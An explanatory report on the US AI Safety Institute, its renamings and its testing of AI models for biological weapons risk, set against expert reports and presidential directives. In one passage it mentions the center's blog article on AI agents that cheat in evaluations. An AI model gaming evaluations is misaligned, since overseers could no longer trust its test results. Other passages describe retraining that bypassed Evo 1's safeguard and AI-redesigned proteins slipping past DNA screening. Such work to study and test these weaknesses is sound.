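# The US AI Safety Institute after 2025 and its testing of AI models for biological weapons risk

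## How the US government came to test AI models for biological risk

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It tests advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, including any that might help someone make a biological weapon. The department founded the unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It received its third name in autumn 2026 because a presidential order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives the new term the definition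 that US law already had for the old one. This report calls the unit "the center" under all three names.

### Frontier models and the worry about biology

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The same model may write software, translate contracts and tutor chemistry students. Its developers train it on text from nearly every field and do not decide in advance everything it will be able to do, so someone has to test it for dangerous abilities, which cannot be inferred from its design.

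Biology stands out because much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in practical know-how. A good deal of the theory is published, but people learn to make laboratory work succeed through training and from experienced colleagues. A model that answers follow-up questions and spots mistakes might replace some of that training and help a non-expert continue where they would otherwise have given up. It might also help a trained person work faster or attempt something that was beyond them. The effect on trained people is harder to test because there are few experts to recruit and no obvious baseline for work that nobody has done before.

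Both worries appear in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which started federal work on the subject. Biden defined "dual-use foundation models" as large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. His first example was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The concern about specialists is less explicit. Biden set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a general model, but a threshold one thousandth as high, 10^23, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, which is a tool for people who already know some biology. He also had the Secretary of Defense commission a study from the National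 Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, on how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks.

The policy began as a precaution and did not rest on a finding that existing models were dangerous. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and asked for a "particular focus on biological weapons".

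### Capability, safeguards, risk and uplift

Arguments about AI and biological weapons often confuse what a model can do, what its developer lets it do, and what harm is likely to follow. A model's biological capability is what it can do in biology that could help someone make or use a weapon. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop misuse. A model with great biological capability may still refuse nearly all requests for dangerous help.

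Biden's definition of a dual-use model was based on capability, so a model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards against dangerous uses. Safeguards can fail, and anyone with the skill can remove them from an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. A test with safeguards on therefore measures something different from a test with them off, and a result means little unless readers know which one the testers ran.

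The real-world risk from a model also depends on how many people want to do harm, what equipment and materials they can get, and who might stop them. A separate part of the 2023 order covered companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to order. Biden wanted them to screen their customers and the sequences they request, because a plan for a weapon can't be carried out without physical materials. If the screening works, a capable model adds less risk than its test scores suggest, so the same scores are more worrying when screening is poor.

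Uplift is the measure that most closely connects a model's capability to risk. It is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Suppose researchers give a harmless laboratory task to two groups of 100 novices, one with the internet and the other with both the internet and the model. If 20 people in the first group and 30 in the second finish the task, the model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points, or by half. If the figures are 60 and 61, the model may give accurate answers on the subject and still have added almost nothing, because people could find what they needed elsewhere. A result of 0 and 3 is harder to interpret. Governments fear even rare successes by people who would otherwise have failed, but in groups of this size chance alone could produce such a gap.

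Even a well-run uplift study uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so testers have to judge how well success at the stand-in predicts success at the real thing. The method is also still unsettled. The center published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on November 24, 2026, and is taking public comments until February 22, 2027. NIST also uses the word "uplift" for the center's studies of how much AI raises productivity.

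### What a government test adds

Developers test their own models and are in some ways better placed to do so than any outsider. They can test throughout training and remove the safeguards at will, and they know how to get the best performance out of the model. In a pre-deployment test, an outside body examines a model before its release, usually with less time and only the access the developer grants.

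The government can contribute classified knowledge. Whether a model's answer would help a weapon-maker depends partly on details that governments classify, and a company's staff may be unable to tell a useful answer from a plausible one. The center's tasks came to include classified testing. In slides on its AI work, NIST listed coordinating classified CBRN testing with other agencies among the jobs the White House had given it.

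A government tester can also put different companies' models through the same test. When each developer writes its own test, one company's "low risk" may describe a quite different result from another's. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, lists a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems the center should tackle. A developer with a release date and competitors also has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, even if everyone involved is honest.

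Testing before release also matters because the developer can still strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Once it publishes an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies. A reassuring result is weaker evidence than it seems, since testers may have failed to draw out a dangerous ability that the model has. If they do find one, the US body that runs the tests has no power to stop the release.

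### Why NIST

The institute's lack of enforcement power comes from being part of NIST. Congress founded NIST in 1901 because poor measurement was holding American industry back against Britain and Germany, according to the Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*. The agency was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its scientists work on subjects such as atomic clocks, materials and computer chips, and they write voluntary standards for industry. IEEE's *NIST*, a profile by the engineers' professional association, describes it as a non-regulatory agency that does not enforce standards. NIST can therefore define a good test for AI models but cannot require companies to use it.

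Still, there were good reasons to give NIST the new work. Biden's October order had already assigned the agency much of it, with 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous behavior) and to start creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST could also build on its earlier AI work, notably the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that build or use AI. At a workshop for the new institute on November 17, 2023, NIST thanked the outside experts who had helped with the framework and presented the institute as a continuation of that collaboration (NIST, 2023).

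The choice to give the agency no enforcement powers suited the state of the science, because there were not yet agreed ways to measure what frontier models could do. It probably suited the companies as well, since a developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model with an agency that cannot punish it. As a result, the agency depends on the developer's goodwill, and a government that wanted firmer control over dangerous models would have needed another way to get it.

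### From the founding to the revocation

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in a speech at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Rappler's report on the speech, *US to launch AI safety institute*, said that the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models, and that Raimondo had promised a formal partnership with the British institute founded at about the same time. The Department of Commerce (2023) said that the institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", and would help the department carry out the duties Biden had just assigned it.

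Biden gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, NIST and several other departments in the order's section on safety and security, but he did not mention an institute there. The Commerce Department created one to help carry out its share.

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of potential dual-use models to report to the government how those models performed in red-team tests. Until NIST had written its guidance, the reports were to cover any testing a company had done on whether its model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. A company that had run no such tests would have had little to report. The institute, by contrast, was to evaluate models itself, but it needed the developers' consent because it had no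 power to compel them. Biden also told the Secretary of Energy to build tools for detecting biological, chemical and nuclear hazards in what models produce, so NIST was not meant to be the only federal tester.

The center took shape over the next year. Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The center opened an office in the San Francisco area, near the main developers. The Department of Commerce said the consortium it had formed to advise on AI safety had about 280 members. The center signed agreements with developers in August 2024, and by the end of the year it had published its first pre-deployment tests, run jointly with the UK institute.

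In October 2024 Biden added to the center's duties through a national security memorandum, which his 2023 executive order had called for. According to NIST's slides, the memorandum made the center the government's main point of contact with industry for testing frontier models and gave it 180 days to test at least two of them before release. The 180 days ended in April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

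Some senators had meanwhile tried to give the institute a more secure legal basis. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that reached the full Senate, opened with a section on the institute. That Congress ended without passing it, so in 2025 the institute was still a department's creation, and its duties came from presidential directives that another president could withdraw.

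Donald Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. His *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, including that one. He told two of his policy directors to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. He also told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind, which put the October memorandum in question as well. A few days later he signed a second order, on AI alone, that required his advisers on technology, AI and national security to review all actions taken under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025).

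Trump's revocation order removed the legal basis for making companies report their red-team results. It also removed the instructions on biosecurity benchmarks and red-teaming guidance that the center had been set up to help carry out. Trump did not abolish the center, and the order does not mention it. Voluntary testing could continue if the new administration wanted it and the developers still agreed.

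When the center was renamed that June, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, judged its primary role to be "more or less the same" in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It is harder to say whether that holds for biological testing through both changes of name, because a program can keep its official role but lose the means to carry it out. The answer depends on what officials have told the center to do about biology and whether it has the people and money to do it. It also depends on which models developers let the center examine, how early, and with which safeguards removed. Other factors are whether the center's methods can detect a dangerous capability, which biological tests it has run, and who controls the findings, including whether the public sees them.

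## What the expert reports asked the government to do

Most of the expert case for federal work on AI and biological weapons comes from four reports from 2024 and 2025. All four recommended that the government monitor dangerous uses of biology. They differed on who should do the work and which AI models mattered most, and only one included a plan for the center to run the tests itself.

### Who wrote them

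The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the 2023 Biden order that requested the study. The Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences paid for it. The committee mainly studied biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from data such as protein structures and DNA sequences and help scientists predict or design molecules. It also studied the datasets behind those tools, and it concentrated on biological agents that could spread and cause an epidemic or pandemic. General chatbots were therefore a minor part of its work.

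Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an independent body in the legislative branch, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Senator Todd Young chaired it and Michelle Rozo was vice chair. The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), in April. The report is mostly about competition with China, and its main request was for at least $15 billion in federal money over five years. Protection against misuse takes up one part of one chapter. The commission had completed the report in 2024, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), so its advice was not a response to the new administration.

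The other two reports came from Washington think tanks. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* in August 2024, nine months after the AI Safety Institute was founded. Georgia Adamson and Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* in 2025, after the institute was first renamed and the White House released its AI Action Plan that July.

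### How close the danger looked

Drexel and Withers judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been only "marginal". CNAS (2024), announcing their report, described the threat of an AI-powered biological catastrophe as "largely speculative". They worried most that general models might soon help terrorists or lone attackers obtain biological agents, particularly by working out why an experiment had failed. They thought it foolish to predict when that would happen, and listed four things to watch: how well general models give experimental instructions, how far laboratory automation reduces the need for skilled people, research on genetic susceptibility to disease, and precision engineering of viruses.

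The National Academies committee found that existing AI design tools could do less as the designs became more complex. The tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably do only local harm. They might be able to model a few features related to how severe a known pathogen is. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Any design would still have to be made and tested in a laboratory, and AI did not necessarily make that easier.

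Adamson and Allen thought the government had less time. They took their central phrase from OpenAI, which in February 2025 described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. They also cited a study by SecureBio, MIT and others in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. In Anthropic's trial on weapons planning, one employee working with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent, above the 80 percent that the company had set as the threshold for a substantially greater risk of catastrophic misuse. These results are evidence that the models had extensive relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that a novice could use them to build a weapon, because the virology test measured advice rather than laboratory work and the average score in Anthropic's trial was below 80 percent.

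The two reports differ partly because the committee studied design tools, while the strongest warnings at CSIS concerned chatbots. Adamson and Allen accepted the committee's account of the current state of design tools but found it less reassuring. They quoted an unnamed biosecurity expert who thought studies like the committee's gave an overly conservative picture, because companies were already building the missing datasets. The expert expected substantial improvement within three to five years. Growth figures from the research institute Epoch AI only partly support this forecast. The computing power used to train the top biological tools grew about 21-fold a year from 2017 to 2021, then slowed to two- or threefold a year.

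*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by researchers from universities, AI companies and research organizations, found no support in the literature for the idea that public chatbots could significantly increase biological risk. It called for controlled experiments and better threat models, meaning explicit accounts of who might do what and by which steps, and warned against "mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigor". Adamson and Allen pointed out that skeptics of the risk had relied on early 2024 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic that found little or no uplift, and that both companies had since changed their assessments. Their reply doesn't address the concern about rigor, and poor government testing can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

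At the end of 2025, Brent and McKelvey raised a different objection in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organization RAND. They argued that existing safety assessments understate the danger because they rely on inadequate benchmarks and assume that making weapons requires tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemistry alone to build a bomb. Chemistry and biology may differ in this respect, so the example isn't conclusive, but if Brent and McKelvey are right, tests that assume a novice will fail in the lab are too reassuring.

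In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* cited controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. This uplift in planning makes the "marginal" verdict of 2024 out of date, but it doesn't show how often a better plan would lead to a working weapon.

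### Who should test, and which models

In its second recommendation, the National Academies committee said that the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute "should develop an 'if-then' strategy" to evaluate data and new AI capabilities continuously. The agencies would first decide which datasets could make a dangerous capability possible. If such a dataset appeared, they would look for models with that capability, and if a model had it, they would watch for dangerous outputs. In one of the committee's examples, if scientists established clear links between viral genetic sequences and disease severity, the agencies should check whether AI models could predict or design that severity. The plan also called for thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment and mitigation.

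This plan calls for monitoring on a timetable that follows the science rather than companies' release dates. The committee wrote that evaluators "may" test design tools in a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. It did not ask for pre-deployment tests of chatbots, or for a test of every new design tool before its release. The committee reasoned that the data must exist before a model can be trained on them, so an agency that watches the data might see a capability coming before anyone trains the model. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind tool that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 200,000 known structures that biologists had spent years collecting.

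The approach needs recognizable thresholds, and these may be hard to find. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, argued in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous biological capability is unlikely to appear at a single clear threshold. It expects a spectrum of uplift because causing harm also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. An agency that waits for a model to cross a threshold could act too late, or its experts could disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

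The commission on biotechnology did not give the center a role at all. Its recommendation 4.4A, in the chapter *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, was that Congress should order the executive branch to promote biotechnology work that is safe, secure and responsible. As one way to do this, the commissioners proposed a new body in the Department of Commerce with five duties:

- identify emerging risks
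- pay for research on biosecurity
- spread good practice
- take over scattered policies such as the rules on dangerous pathogens and the screening of DNA orders
- work with other countries

The first duty includes laboratory testing of "equipment and advanced tools", which could cover AI design tools, but the commissioners did not ask for pre-deployment tests of AI models. They mentioned the AI Safety Institute only as an example of slow government, because it took a year after the release of ChatGPT to create it. The new body they proposed would have been in the same department as the center, Commerce, which they chose partly because of NIST's experience with measurement and standards.

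By August 2025, Young was preparing bills, including a bipartisan one on biosecurity, to carry out the commission's recommendations, according to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025).

Of the four recommendations, the one from CNAS is closest to a general test program for chatbots. Drexel and Withers called for "regular, rigorous assessments" of foundation models (large general models, including those behind chatbots) across "the full bioweapons lifecycle", not only the early questions about choosing an agent. Their summary does not say which agency should run the assessments or require them before release. In the long term, they suggested licensing a narrow set of design tools with potentially catastrophic capabilities, but only if such capabilities began to appear.

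Adamson and Allen's recommendations apply most directly to the center. They asked lawmakers to fund its existing work, which they said already included pre-deployment tests of commercial models for biological risks. They also asked for the center to lead new tests of frontier biological design tools, with help from partner institutes abroad and the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that the center convenes. To spare ordinary academic software, the center would test only the most powerful tools, identified by measures such as training compute and training dataset size.

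The Department of Commerce's new instructions had narrowed the center's focus to commercial AI systems, but many leading design tools are not commercial. Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of a vast range of organisms, came from the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia. Adamson and Allen could not tell whether the center would count such a model as commercial, and urged it to do so.

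Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University had gone further on timing than any of the four reports, arguing in July 2024 that evaluators should check both chatbots and biological models for high-consequence risks before deployment. In March 2025, when the new administration was seeking ideas for its AI plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) urged it to direct "AISI or its equivalent" to develop ways of testing AI models for biosecurity vulnerabilities. The wording suggests that the Center was not sure the institute would survive. After the institute survived under a new name, the Center's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommended that the renamed institute start with the outcomes that matter most, above all pandemics, then work back to the capabilities that could produce them and build evaluations for those.

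The common statement that experts had called for government testing of new AI models is most accurate for CSIS and Johns Hopkins. It is true of CNAS in general terms and only loosely true of the National Academies. The commission did not call for such testing.

### Data, models or DNA orders

These differences come from a disagreement about where a government can best intervene to stop people from making biological weapons. It could monitor the data used to train biological tools, control the models, or check orders at the companies that make DNA.

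The National Academies committee had the most confidence in monitoring data and the least in restricting who may use a tool. It cited vaccine researchers working on mpox who were locked out of AlphaFold 3 for several weeks because its developers had meant to block certain viral designs. The committee doubted that such controls would stop sophisticated misusers. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), also advised against "managed access", which requires users to be approved before they can run a tool, for current tools. Nobody had defined the threats well enough to say which tools needed it, and it would be too expensive for the academic groups that build many of them.

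Adamson and Allen concluded that the government should test the strongest biological AI tools and improve screening of DNA orders. Safeguards inside an open model can be weak. The developers of Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had got around this safeguard by retraining the model on data from a benign family of viruses that infect humans. Few models have even this much protection. Adamson and Allen reported an Epoch AI survey of 370 biological models in which fewer than 3 percent had any safeguards.

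Nearly all the experts wanted stronger screening of DNA synthesis orders. The National Academies committee considered DNA synthesis a critical chokepoint but called screening "an imperfect control point", since some people will find ways around commercial suppliers. Adamson and Allen were more worried about screening that compares orders with lists of known threats. They cited a December 2024 study in which AI-redesigned proteins got past the screening software of major suppliers. Because the test had revealed this weakness, the researchers were able to adjust the software and raise detection to as much as 97 percent. The commission added that the government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance, and that the resulting frameworks covered only federally funded research.

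In *Anticipating Biological Risk* (2024), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the broadest case for not relying on AI controls alone. Batalis pointed out that pathogens can already do great harm without AI, so policymakers need tools that work whatever the source of a threat. Screening is one such tool, because a supplier can stop a dangerous order whether or not an AI model helped the customer. Governments can use model tests to judge how urgently they need the other controls, and developers can use them to learn that a model needs stronger safeguards. But the tests can't stop anyone by themselves, so their value depends on whether someone acts on the results.

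### A checklist for the center

The following list, which no single report contains, combines the reports' recommendations with what those recommendations would need in order to work. A testing program that remained intact in substance through the center's name changes should be able to meet most of it.

1. The center needs a legal mandate. The commission wanted Congress to act, and the NTI (2025), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wanted Congress to designate or create a lead agency for biosecurity oversight. Adamson and Allen thought the center already had a clear mandate from the White House, but a president can withdraw that kind. The United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains.

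2. It needs expert staff, and steady money to keep them. Adamson and Allen pointed out that the administration was giving the center more work while proposing to cut NIST's budget. In *Risky Business*, NTI asked for annual funding for the center.

3. Testers need access to a model while its developer can still change it. Pannu and colleagues made this demand most directly. For biological design tools the committee's logic would have the work start earlier still, when the data appear.

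4. The center needs sound measures of uplift. Skeptics and alarmed experts agree on this, although they expect better measures to prove opposite things. A good test would not treat a high exam score as proof of danger or a low one as proof of safety.

5. Testers need classified knowledge of real threats. None of the four reports makes this a separate demand, so it is an inference. The committee wanted evaluations to rest on "real-world threat models" and paired the center with the Department of Defense, and Adamson and Allen wanted the TRAINS Taskforce involved. EBRC's complaint that threat models for design tools were missing points the same way.

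6. The findings have to reach people who can act on them. The committee wanted thresholds that would trigger mitigation, and the commission wanted science built into enforcement. The center can't block a release, so its results must go to someone who can fix the model, hold it back or strengthen defenses elsewhere. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposed in August 2026 that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards, with the center's technical standards to guide them.

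## What the center was told to do

No law sets out the center's duties. Presidents and commerce secretaries have written them, and their wording shows what officials wanted from the center on biology at each stage, though not whether the staff did the work. It also shows which duties the center would be neglecting if it stopped testing models for biological capability.

### The duties before June 2025

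In the strategic vision that Raimondo released in May 2024, the institute set itself three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread good safety practice, and to support the institutions and communities working on AI safety. It understood risk broadly, as harm to national security, public safety or individual rights. Biology was therefore one concern among many, which ranged from unfair hiring tools to models that could help terrorists.

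Biden's national security memorandum of that October was far more specific. Besides setting the 180-day deadline for testing two models, Biden told the institute to build a lasting ability to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. These tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and a model's ability to act on its own, while the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks. The first two tests had to examine, among other things, whether the models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. This was close to what the experts at CSIS and Johns Hopkins wanted, because it covered biology, the strongest models and the period before release. Its weakness was that Biden had three months left in office.

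### The new list of June 3, 2025

The Trump administration took more than four months to decide what to do with the institute, which had narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. In May 2025 officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. Under an early draft of the press release, it kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

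By the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on June 3, "safety" had been dropped from both the institute's name and its duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word only to refer to the old institute. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which limits he meant, since the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

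The six duties that follow his remarks are worded more calmly, and on biology they are close to Biden's memorandum. The table compares them with the 2024 duties.

| Subject | Duties in 2024 | Duties from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Named | Named, as one of the "demonstrable risks" |
| Cybersecurity and chemical weapons | Named | Named, in the same phrase |
| Models acting on their own | Named | Not named, except for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' models |
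| Public safety and individual rights | Part of the mission | Not named |
| Which models | Frontier models | "Commercial AI systems" |
| When to test | Before release | No timing given |
| Terms with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Secrecy | Leads unclassified tests | Leads unclassified tests |
| Guidelines | On AI safety | On AI security, plus help with voluntary industry standards |
| Other agencies | Works with defense, energy and security agencies | The same, now including joint evaluations |
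| Foreign models | No separate duty | Assess their capabilities, their spread, and any backdoors or foreign influence |
| Foreign governments | Cooperate on AI safety | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology |

The word "unclassified" was already in Biden's memorandum, so using it again was not a demotion, even though much of the knowledge about biological weapons is secret. Lutnick's department also told the center to develop methods and run evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

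The omission of timing from the 2025 list matters more. Biden wanted tests before release, when they are most useful. The center can still run such tests if a developer agrees, but nothing in the list requires them, so it could meet all six of its duties while examining only models already released.

Two of the center's six duties concern foreign AI. Neither mentions biology, but an assessment of what an adversary's model can do may include what it can do in biology. The center can also test foreign open-weight models without permission, and according to NIST it tested one, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. But such tests come too late to change the model, and they take up staff who could be testing American models before release.

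The duty to resist foreign regulation could conflict with the center's testing. If the center found that an American model gave real help with a biological weapon, a foreign government could use the finding to justify restrictions on the model, and the center might then have to oppose rules based on its own evidence. So far the duty has not ended cooperation abroad. The center has worked with the UK institute since its first renaming, and NIST has publicized key practices published by an international network on AI measurement and evaluation.

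### What "demonstrable" may exclude

Lutnick's department told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", but did not define "demonstrable". A plausible meaning is that testers can show the risk by experiment, for instance by measuring whether a model solves laboratory problems better than trained virologists do. The word can't mean that the harm has already happened, because the department listed biosecurity as an example, and in 2025 the case for worrying about AI and biological weapons rested on tests and expert judgment, not on attacks.

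Even this looser meaning of "demonstrable" favors some biological tests over others. A set of exam questions yields a score within hours. It is much harder to demonstrate uplift for experts, or rare successes such as three novices in a hundred finishing a task that nobody in the comparison group could. The National Academies committee's "if-then" strategy could also be at a disadvantage, because under it agencies watch for a capability that doesn't yet exist. An official who took "demonstrable" strictly could reject all three as speculation.

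The word has some merit because it fits the call for rigor in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and because a center that reports only what it can show is harder to dismiss.

The department was probably thinking of other subjects when it chose the word. Lutnick's complaint about censorship suggests that one was work on bias and misinformation, and the missing line on models that act on their own suggests that another was concern about losing control of AI. The center has not kept strictly to its three examples. It has published a blog article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations and, in autumn 2026, practices for handling incidents while developers train and test their models. The phrase "such as" leaves the list open, so a director can look further but also has a reason to refuse.

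### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House gave biology more prominence seven weeks later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity", it asked the center to work with national security agencies and research institutions to build national security evaluations and keep them up to date. In a separate part on frontier models, the center was to lead tests for national security risks with developers and agencies that understand biological risks. The plan brought back the word "frontier", which Lutnick's department had left out, but not the requirement to test before release.

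The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had asked the administration to make biosecurity a priority for the center, welcomed both provisions. Its guide to the plan said that Biden's memorandum had contained a similar provision on frontier models. The guide also warned the center against copying AI companies, whose system cards describe many complex biology tests, because running dozens of such tests would be hard to sustain on public money and could draw attention to lower-consequence risks.

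The plan left open which specialized biological models the center should test. Johns Hopkins argued that a very small number posed risks comparable to those of frontier models. It reasoned that general chatbots mostly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also increase the maximum harm a weapon could do. Chatbots can now operate such models, which makes the two harder to separate. Johns Hopkins's main example was Evo 2, then the largest biological model, which took 2.25 × 10^24 computing operations to train. That is about 22 times the threshold Biden set in 2023 for reporting on biological models, but about 2 percent of his threshold for general ones.

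After Trump revoked Biden's order, neither threshold applied, and Commerce and the White House did not give the center a replacement. Johns Hopkins suggested that the center choose models by their training data, size, generality and ability to work with other models, and then offer the developers testing. This would solve the problem CSIS had raised about the word "commercial", because the center would pick models for their capabilities, regardless of who sold them.

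The rest of the plan's biosecurity section was about DNA orders and gave the center no role. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce the rule instead of accepting their word that they comply. The White House science office was to set up a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, partly to catch people who split a dangerous sequence into pieces and order them from different companies. Carrying this out would meet the most widely shared demand in the expert reports.

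### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the June 2025 change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to the center's continuing focus on evaluating models and finding security weaknesses. FedScoop had reached much the same conclusion about the center's primary role.

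Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School. He saw the renaming as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

The texts support Carson's reading on biology. The center kept its duties to write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements, test models and work with security agencies, and biosecurity was still named. The center also remained industry's primary point of contact in government, a role Biden had given it. The Action Plan then strengthened the biological part. But Carson's reading is wrong about timing, because the new list of duties didn't mention testing before release, which had been central to the institute's work with developers.

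Carvao is closer to the truth about the center as a whole. The officials who wrote the new list removed individual rights and added duties concerning foreign competitors and foreign rules, which are about national advantage. The point about public accountability is weaker, because the institute had always tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The public already had few ways to hold the institute or the developers accountable before 2025.

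The texts cannot settle the matter alone, and Carson added that lawmakers now had to make sure the center had enough resources and authority.

### From AI to SI

The second renaming began with President Trump's objection to the word "artificial". He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that it made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

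On September 29 he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and says they "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms there. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the order, found that it set no date for the switch and did not require agencies to change documents they had already issued.

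NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by September 30 and was using the center's third name by October. Officials chose the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence rather than replacing "AI" with "SI" to make "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name puts innovation before standards and adds one S to the old abbreviation.

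NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties that Lutnick's department had, in the same order, with "AI" changed to "SI". The center still leads unclassified evaluations and still focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The only other notable change is that the center is now to work on standards with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Johns Hopkins had already used the phrase "NIST staff" in its guide to the Action Plan, so that edit predates the second renaming.

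The center's reports from before the order still carry the name CAISI. One of them assesses GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. According to Stanciuc, the order also exempts existing contracts, so it gave developers no reason to renegotiate their agreements with the center.

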